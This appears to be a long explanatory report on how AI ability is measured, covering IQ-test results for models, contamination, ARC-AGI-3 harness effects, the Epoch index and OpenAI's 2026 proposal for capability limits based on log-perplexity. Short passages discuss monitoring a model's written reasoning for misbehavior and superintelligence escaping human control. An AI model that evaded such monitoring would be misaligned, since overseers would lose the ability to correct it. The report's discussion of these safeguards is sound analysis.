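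Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about resilience because of how software security developed. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defense, partly because defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do. But before defenses improved, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another rough transition and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

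For that reason, they accept that briefly restricting access to an advanced model may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. Even this policy requires tests of particular capabilities, because someone has to notice when a model becomes that good at hacking.

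## AI results on IQ tests and what they measure

Most claims that AI has passed the human average on an IQ test come from TrackingAI, a website that Maxim Lott runs. He has been giving matrix puzzles to AI models since early 2024, and the best models now outscore nearly all people. It is less clear what the scores reveal about a machine, because they can depend on whether the model receives a puzzle as text or as an image, and on whether the puzzle was already on the internet. Psychologists have also given models parts of a professional IQ test, where the same model can score above 99 percent of people on one task and below 99 percent on another.

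### When models passed 100 and 130

TrackingAI uses two sets of puzzles. One is Mensa Norway's test, which anyone can take online. Lott keeps the other off the internet so that models can't learn the answers in training. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes the second set as 100 pattern-recognition questions. TrackingAI scores both sets against a human average of 100, and each published score is the average of a model's seven most recent attempts.

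In Lott's results from March 2024, GPT-4 solved an average of 13 of the 35 public puzzles, which he converted to an IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3 became the first model to score above 100, according to Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024). That September, OpenAI released o1, which reasons step by step before it answers. It solved 25 of the 35 puzzles, a better score than nine in ten people get, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

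OpenAI's o3 became the first model to pass 130 on the public test when it scored 136 in April 2025, but it scored only 116 on the unpublished set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 130 on the unpublished set in late 2025, according to Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 142 on Mensa Norway IQ test*. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the first model to score above 130 on that set, with 136. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and other strong models scored between 117 and 123, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

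| Date | Model | Public Mensa Norway test | Unpublished set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Above 100 | |
| September 2024 | o1 | About 120 | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 142 | About 130 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | | 136 |

The first score above 100, the human average, is harder to date on the unpublished set. It came no later than April 2025, by which time o3 had scored 116 and OpenAI's o1 Pro had scored 107. On both sets, the best models took roughly a year to go from average to the top 2 percent of people.

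The public test has little room left to show improvement. Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145, and Gemini 3 Pro was already within three points of that in 2025. In spring 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150, so TrackingAI must have extended the scale itself. A jump from 145 to 150 on this test therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at anything.

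If 13 correct answers give an IQ score of 85 and 35 give a score of 145, only about eleven more correct answers separate an average score from one in the top 2 percent.

### Words, pictures and a score of 73

A person who takes a matrix test sees a grid of shapes. The first models Lott tested received a written description of the grid instead, as text-only models still do, while models that accept images get the picture. Someone who writes "a black circle in the top left corner, with one line through it" has already found the shapes, noticed which features might matter and named them, so the model only has to work out the rule. But the description doesn't simply make the test easier, because a person might find a puzzle much harder to solve from a description than from a picture.

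For a long time, models scored much higher when they were given the puzzles as text rather than as images. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test with text, which is in the top tenth of people, and 86 with images, which is in the bottom fifth. In June that year, the ten highest-scoring models on the public test were all working from text, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025).

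The pattern had become less consistent by spring 2026. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro joint first on the public test with 145. The Bulgarian site Money.bg (2026), which covered the same ranking, listed the text version last with 73. Claude 4.6 Opus, however, scored 130 from text and less than 100 from images. By July, GPT-5.6 was scoring 136 in both formats on the unpublished set.

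GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 probably doesn't reflect its reasoning ability. CryptoSlate reported a score of 150 for the same model at about the same time. A later model, GPT-5.5 Pro, also scored 73 on the public test but 130 on the unpublished one. If it had memorized answers, it should have done better on the public test. Exactly the same very low score from two strong models looks more like a fault in the testing, such as software that failed to record their answers. TrackingAI doesn't publish confidence intervals, so readers can't easily tell such a fault from a real weakness.

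A risk threshold meant as a trigger would have the same problem. If governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model with an IQ above 130, GPT-5.4 Pro would have needed them based on its score of 145 or 150 but not its score of 73, and someone would have had to decide which result counted.

The date when "AI" passed the human average is the date when the best model did. According to Money.bg, only 10 models in TrackingAI's 2025 ranking scored above 100 on the public test, and 17 did in 2026. Several widely used systems, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, were still below the human average that spring.

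### Whether models had seen the answers

Lott created his second set of puzzles to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The public test has been online for years, and solutions that people post may end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on those solutions can answer correctly from memory, so its score doesn't show that it could have worked out the answers.

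In April 2025, every model for which CryptoSlate gives both scores did worse on the unpublished set. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 9 points lower, o1 Pro 15, o3 20 and GPT-4o 31. Contamination could explain these gaps, but so could a harder unpublished set. The difference in difficulty wouldn't matter if TrackingAI had tested enough people on the unpublished set to know how many right answers an average person gets, but it hasn't explained how it converts right answers into IQ points. Giving both sets to the same few hundred people would test the conversion. If they also scored 20 points lower on the unpublished set, the conversion would be at fault and o3's gap would not be evidence of memorization.

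The gap varies a lot between models, which a harder test alone wouldn't obviously explain. Some models may have seen more of the public answers than others. With only seven attempts per model, some of the variation could also be due to chance.

Keeping puzzles off the internet doesn't keep them completely secret, because Lott has to send them to the companies' computers whenever he tests a model. A model can also learn a type of puzzle without seeing the particular one on the test. Matrix puzzles use a fairly small stock of rules, such as rotating a shape, moving a line across, or combining the first two pictures to make the third. A model that has read thousands of worked examples will recognize these rules quickly. TrackingAI's researchers accept that they can't rule out such indirect exposure.

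Even so, memorization is a poor explanation for most of the progress. In 2024, when Lott first gave models his new puzzles, which none of them could have seen, o1 kept its large lead over the others, The Deep Dive reported. If o1 had got ahead by memorizing the public answers, it should have lost that lead. The best score on the unpublished set then rose from 116 to 136 in 15 months. The models are almost certainly reasoning through puzzles they haven't seen, although the puzzles are of a very familiar kind.

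### A professional IQ test

Matrix puzzles are only one part of a professional IQ test. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave six AI models from 2024 or earlier most of the WAIS-IV, an older edition of the Wechsler scale. They turned the questions into text or images, and trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the test's usual rules. The researchers left out the tasks that need hands, such as arranging blocks, so they had no score for processing speed.

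The models did extremely well with words and numbers. Five of the six scored between 136 and 145 on verbal comprehension, and all six scored at least 139 on working memory. On visual reasoning, five scored lower than 99 percent of people. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, about the 10th percentile.

Averaging the three scores hides this pattern. The last column below is a simple average. The test's publisher calculates IQ differently, so these numbers are not official IQs.

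| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Visual reasoning | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |

For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash comes out as follows:

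(114 + 139 + 50) / 3 = 101

A person with an average of 101 would usually have three scores fairly near 100. An employer could expect them to follow a conversation, remember a phone number and find the missing piece of a pattern about as well as most people. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored better than 82 percent of people on verbal tasks and 99 percent on working memory, but worse than 99.9 percent on visual reasoning, so its average is a poor guide to how well it does on any of the three. By this calculation, all six models had passed the human average, but five of them would still have done very poorly on visual puzzles.

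Even the separate scores combine very different results. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the top mark for general knowledge but scored only at the 9th percentile for vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 81 for visual reasoning combines an average result on picture puzzles about balancing weights with a result in the lowest 0.1% for noticing what is missing from a picture.

These results are old by the standards of the field. To test later models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built their own benchmark, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It has nine parts and 428 new questions, many of them much harder than any on the Wechsler scale. For example, the Wechsler memory tasks stop at eight or nine digits or letters, while the new ones go up to 1,600. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models they tested.

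| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sequence in reverse | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Balancing weights, described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balancing weights, shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The two balancing tasks use the same equations, so the difference between their scores shows how much worse the models did with pictures than with words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 points lower with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had no gap. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that AI has a deep bias toward language and that some visual skills have largely stagnated. Their results for the earlier models support this, but a rise from 53 to 80 percent, most of which came with the newest models, is hard to call stagnation. At least on these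 tasks, the profile is less uneven now than it was in 2024.

The new benchmark can't show when AI reaches human parity, because it compares models only with other models. It doesn't show whether 80 percent on visual patterns is better or worse than an average adult would score. The paper introducing it also predicts that it will soon become useless for tracking progress, because Gemini 3.1 Pro already has full marks on all four memory tasks.

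### Ten abilities and two ways to average them

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes an AGI score that covers a wider range of abilities than the Wechsler scale. A score of 100 percent means matching a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
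| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but did not improve at storing new memories. A person who couldn't form lasting memories would need constant care, even if they were very good at mathematics.

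GPT-4 scored 2 out of 10 for working memory in *A Definition of AGI*, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on the Wechsler version, better than 99.9 percent of people. The two tests use the same name for different things. The Wechsler tasks used short strings of digits and letters and some arithmetic. *A Definition of AGI* also tests whether a system can remember voices, keep track of where it is in a space, and answer questions about a long video. Whether AI has matched people at "memory" therefore depends on which tasks are meant.

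*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, also from 2025, uses the same ten scores for GPT-5 and arrives at about 24 percent. Its objection to the ordinary average is that a high score in one area can offset a zero in another. Other averages penalize low scores more heavily. A geometric average of ten scores, for instance, multiplies them together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some stricter than the geometric, and GPT-5's zero for storing memories lowers most of them.

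Which total is better depends on what it is used for. If a job needs all ten abilities at once, the weakest one limits performance, so 24 percent is the more realistic total. But an attacker may need only two or three of the abilities, so the ten individual scores are more useful than either total for judging danger.

### IQ scores without an IQ test

Some widely shared IQ numbers for AI don't come from an IQ test. The website AI IQ, for example, converts a model's results on ordinary AI benchmarks into an IQ. The designer of such a conversion has to decide which benchmark result corresponds to 100 and which to 130, and the model's IQ depends heavily on that decision.

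*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* uses a more transparent method, which converts an AI's result to an IQ based on how few people could match it. About 7,000 young Americans a year qualify for the AIME, a selective mathematics contest, out of roughly 4.1 million born in the same year. That is about 1 in 600, the same as the share of people with an IQ above 144. In 2026, two Chinese systems got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 1 in 8 million people, or an IQ of 177.

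The arithmetic is right, but it treats everyone who never entered the contest as if they had entered and lost. Many of them never had a good teacher or any interest in the subject, so the 177 figure partly measures how few people train for the Olympiad. It also covers only mathematics, where AI is exceptionally strong. The same calculation for noticing what is missing from a picture would have given most 2024 models an IQ of about 55.

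### Whether the same score means the same thing

Psychologists can compare two groups' test scores only if the test measures the same trait in the same way in both. They call this condition measurement invariance. For people and machines it would require, for every question on the test:

P(right answer | ability, person) = P(right answer | ability, machine)

A test is invariant between a person and a machine if, when they have the same underlying ability, they have the same chance of getting any given question right. It isn't invariant if something other than that ability makes a question easier for one of them. For example, a mathematics test written in English isn't invariant between native speakers and people still learning the language, because equally good mathematicians from the two groups will get different scores.

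To check the condition, researchers normally give the test to large samples of both groups. They then see whether the same questions are hard for both and whether the parts of the test correlate in the same way. This is difficult with AI because there are only a few dozen leading models, and many of them share a developer and much of their training text. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that abilities fit together in a model as they do in a human brain.

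Their own results suggest that the condition fails. They ordered the words in their vocabulary test from common to rare. People know fewer of the words as such a list goes on, but the models found the rare words about as easy as the common ones. Psychologists include vocabulary in IQ tests partly because people meet a rare word only a few times and have to work out its meaning, so a large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning. A model that has read a large part of the internet has met even rare words very often, so its vocabulary shows how much text it learned from and is much weaker evidence of how well it reasons.

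Tests of memory for digits have the same problem. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a language model can refer back to them in its input as it answers. Because people and models do the task quite differently, it isn't surprising that a high score goes with other strengths in people but not in machines.

Scores are still informative without invariance. A model that solves 33 of 35 puzzles has solved more than an average adult would, but this comparison doesn't extend to the other abilities that a person who solved 33 would probably have.

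The human norms are also based on human test conditions. People take the Mensa Norway test once and have 25 minutes to finish it. A model can do an enormous amount of calculation in that time, and its published score is an average over seven attempts. A model's score may rise if the company lets it think for longer, even if the model itself is unchanged, and the human norms don't account for this.

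### Games without instructions

The best answer to doubts about contamination is a test that nobody could have practiced. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced one in March. The test consists of small turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions or language. The player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers avoided anything that depends on outside knowledge.

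The nonprofit ARC Prize based the human standard on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions taken by the people who finished. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that median. This standard is stricter than the phrase "average adult" suggests, because the median excludes people who gave up on the level.

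At first, AI did very poorly on simple games that ordinary members of the public could finish. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent. That same month, GPT-5.6 set the record of 136 on TrackingAI's unpublished matrix puzzles, which would have put it in the top 1 percent of people. This is probably the clearest evidence that a high matrix score doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

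The gap closed within two months. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

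Part of the jump came from a change in the test conditions. Evaluators connect a model to a game through software called a harness, which shows it the screen and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Astra scored 99.9 percent in the second harness, but its best score in the standard one was 62.7 percent. The fair comparison with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent is 62.7 percent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out after TNW's earlier coverage had mixed the two harnesses' scores.

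OpenAI had already noticed how much the harness affects scores. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Letting it do so is arguably fairer, since people don't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone, and now publishes results from both setups. The disagreement is about whether to test the model or the whole product that people use.

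By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly 98 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the more generous harness for its perfect score. In a separate contest for independent teams, whose programs had to run offline, the winner reached 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

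These results greatly strengthen the case that AI can reason about unfamiliar problems. The games weren't matrix puzzles in another form, and a model that only remembered old answers couldn't have worked out new rules in fewer moves than people need. Astra did this partly by inventing a compact notation for each game to record the objects' positions and its planned next moves.

But the games are much simpler than starting a company or running a laboratory. They have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, and nobody in them lies or changes their mind.

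### Claims that AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* collected the objections. ARC Prize had tested the model and praised it highly, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of grid games could show that a system meets that definition.

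Astra's results on other tests were mixed. It scored 61 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6, and below rival models from Anthropic and Meta. It did worse than GPT-5.6 on a test of ordinary office work from 44 occupations, which would be odd if Astra were the first AGI.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were worried because OpenAI had revised several published results after the launch. For example, it cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2 percent to 2.0 percent and then changed it back. The ARC-AGI-3 score had changed even before the launch, from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 percent on the public page. Neither score is false, since both appear in ARC Prize's own results for different reasoning settings. OpenAI reported the best of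 six settings. The difference is trivial here, but reporting only the best result could matter a great deal on a test where scores vary widely between settings.

The argument about AGI is mostly about which human standard to use, and AI has met some of them and not others.

| Human standard | Test | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult (IQ 100) | Public Mensa Norway test | March 2024, Claude 3, with puzzles in words |
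| Average adult (IQ 100) | TrackingAI's unpublished set | By April 2025 |
| Top 2 percent (IQ 130) | Public Mensa Norway test | April 2025, o3 |
| Top 2 percent (IQ 130) | TrackingAI's unpublished set | About 130 in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro; 136 in July 2026, GPT-5.6 |
| Average adult (100) | Wechsler verbal comprehension | All six models tested, from 2024 or earlier |
| Average adult (100) | Wechsler visual reasoning | None of those six; the best scored 81 |
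| Median of the people who finished each level | ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, in the more generous harness |
| Well-educated adult | Ten-ability AGI score | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57 percent in 2025 |
| Anyone, at learning any skill | No agreed test | Brockman suggested GPT-6 Astra; ARC Prize made no such claim |

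## Whether one score can track AI ability and set limits

A human IQ test can mislead when a machine takes it, but researchers can also build a score from AI models' own results, without using human norms. Such a score is useful only if models that are good at one kind of task are usually good at others. Otherwise it would hide differences between abilities as much as an average of the Wechsler scores does. This question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed that AI companies use one measurement to help decide how capable their models may become.

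### Whether AI models have a general factor

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers collect many models' scores on the same tests and check whether models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. Burnell and colleagues did this for 29 language models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) described the results better than one. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They found a general factor, and larger models tended to score higher on it, but they left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

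These findings don't necessarily conflict. Reasoning and comprehension could be separate factors in models and still rise together, as broad abilities do in people.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to predict the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks from a single ability score for each model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the score accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. This looks like a stronger general factor than the human one, since the best single average accounted for only about 45 percent of the variation in Clearer Thinking's data on people.

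The comparison is misleading, though, because the people were alive at the same time and had brains of the same design, while the models span several years in which companies added computing power, data and better training methods. Newer models improved at nearly everything. Similarly, newer laptops have both faster processors and better screens, even though a faster processor doesn't improve the screen.

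Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve as companies build better models. Let T be the standard deviation of this shared improvement across the sample, and S the standard deviation of everything that affects only one of the skills. The correlation between the two skills is then:

r = T² / (T² + S²)

Suppose scores on two tests both rise as newer models are released, and the standard deviation due to this shared trend is three times that due to unrelated variation in each test. The correlation between the scores is then 0.9. Among models released in the same month, the trend adds almost no variation, so the correlation is close to zero. A strong general factor across several years of models therefore doesn't prove that any two abilities depend on each other.

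Companies can also choose which abilities to improve. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a test of fixing software than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test of recognizing places from pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. If a company trained a model heavily on hacking, its hacking could improve much faster than its general score, even if the two had been closely correlated in earlier models.

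### How Epoch builds its index

A single benchmark can't track AI for long. Understanding AI, a newsletter, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-2 scored 32 percent, not much better than guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44 percent. GPT-4 reached 86 percent and GPT-4.1 90 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

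The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to one half, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

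For example, GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope (α) of 2, the formula gives GPT-4o 39 percent and GPT-5 79 percent. In practice, the scores are known, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 of them. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. If one was tested only on easy benchmarks and another only on hard ones, a third tested on both can connect them.

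The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set one easy benchmark's difficulty to zero, and Epoch rescales the results for its public index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

Those numbers look like IQs, but the sample includes no people, so a score of 100 doesn't mean average human ability and no score means human parity. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, points out that the size of each step also comes partly from the modeling assumptions. The index can show that one model is better than another at benchmarks, but it can't show that a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 170.

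Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174, in late November 2026, when their best models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores near the top are fairly uncertain. In Epoch AI's table from that summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 169. That interval is 11 points wide, the same as the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5, which came out ten months earlier. If governments had set a limit at 165, nobody could have said with confidence whether Fable 5 was above it.

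### Benchmark scores and real work

Two models can have the same index score but quite different strengths, as the results for Claude and Gemini models suggest. A rule based on the index would treat them the same.

A high score can also overstate how well a model does real work, because benchmarks favor tasks with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that AI's progress may be less general than Epoch's measurements suggest, because they include too few tasks that are hard to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, and finds that forecasts based on index scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can complete, and that the error is growing.

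This bias could matter less for predicting danger, since much of hacking is also easy to check. An index that leans toward easily checked tasks could overstate how useful a model is in an office but still give a fair idea of how well it attacks software. It would be a worse guide to political manipulation, where results are slow and ambiguous.

### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI's proposal relies on a very different kind of measurement. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and code. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing code that works and being helpful. Log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts after pretraining alone:

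log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(right token)

N is the number of tokens in a piece of text, which must be new to the model, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, based on everything before it. The sum runs over all N tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that gave every right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would score 1.39.

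OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November 2026. They come from code in OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of training. The third column below converts them into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
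|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

These small improvements multiply over a long text. GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, a difference of 0.143 per token. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 14.3, so Astra gives a typical passage of that length more than a million times the probability that GPT-4o does. Much of that gain may come from understanding what the code is for, since a programmer's next line is easier to guess if you know the programmer's goal.

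Pachocki thinks log-perplexity will remain useful after today's benchmarks are obsolete. OpenAI has tracked it for years, while the tests that suited GPT-2 were largely saturated by GPT-4. He also argues that progress in prediction is the main source of unplanned abilities. If he is right, log-perplexity could supplement lists of dangerous capabilities by indicating that new abilities are likely, even when nobody knows what to test for.

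He worries that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining. He thinks a burst of discoveries like the recent one in mathematics could come as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring AI probably won't keep up. He therefore proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

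On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ." They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

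### Whether the number predicts new abilities

The link between log-perplexity and particular abilities is clear only in hindsight. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki agrees that the link wasn't clear in advance. His window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from recent progress, and nobody has identified a particular danger that begins there.

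Mowshowitz adds that the mathematical breakthroughs may not have come from better prediction. Many things about AI were improving at once, so almost any measure that moved steadily would have reached a new value when the proofs arrived. Log-perplexity also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so someone who tracked only that number would have missed nearly all the changes in OpenAI's models over that period.

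In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that, across 13 OpenAI models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a log-perplexity of 0.732. If the new rate continued from there, a model would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching those levels would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years.

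The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed to the design of the newest models. A one-time catch-up would soon slow down, but companies negotiating a shared limit would be unwise to count on that, since they might need more than a few months to agree.

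Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible error. Some details of a text are unpredictable however clever the reader is, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the removable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same drop removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to correspond to large gains in intelligence, so equal drops in error may not be equally safe.

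### The missing human value

A limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people requires a human score for comparison. IQ is defined relative to human scores, but neither Pachocki's figures nor Altman and Brockman's proposal includes a human score for log-perplexity.

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in two experiments. In one, people tried to guess the next token exactly. In the other, the researchers estimated human perplexity from people's judgments of how likely different tokens were. People did consistently worse than even the smallest version of GPT-3 in both experiments.

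Measured by log-perplexity, AI passed human level before ChatGPT existed. Those models could not reliably hold a conversation, let alone threaten human control of the future. A limit set at human parity would have stopped AI development around 2020, and one set slightly above human level would have had nearly the same effect.

Predicting tokens is an odd task for people. They hardly ever practice it, and they can understand a sentence without guessing whether its author will write "begin" or "start". *General capability* compares a model's prediction score to a person's reaction time. The comparison is apt, since reaction time correlates somewhat with intelligence, but reaction time would be a poor basis for choosing a surgeon.

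Developers could define the human value indirectly by finding a model that matches experts at some important job and using its log-perplexity as the reference. But another model with the same log-perplexity might be far better or worse at the job because of its later training, so the reference would go out of date whenever that training improved. Altman and Brockman also want limits to rise as human capabilities grow, and there is no obvious way to calculate how much the reference log-perplexity should fall when people become better educated or better equipped.

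A limit can work without a human score to compare it with. Companies could agree to stop and check at 0.70. But that agreement wouldn't settle how far AI should exceed people, which Altman and Brockman call one of the most consequential questions of our time.

### Comparing one company's figures with another's

Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a pretraining loss of 0.313 in 2023, lower than the 0.732 of OpenAI's best model in November 2026, but Claude 1 was the weaker model. The companies measure loss on different text and may divide it into tokens differently, so their figures aren't comparable.

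The way a company divides text into tokens affects its model's log-perplexity, which is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, and the negative natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to 200 for each. A model that divides the file into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that divides it into 200 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which converts the total to bits and divides it by the file's length in bytes. Both models would then score about 0.29.

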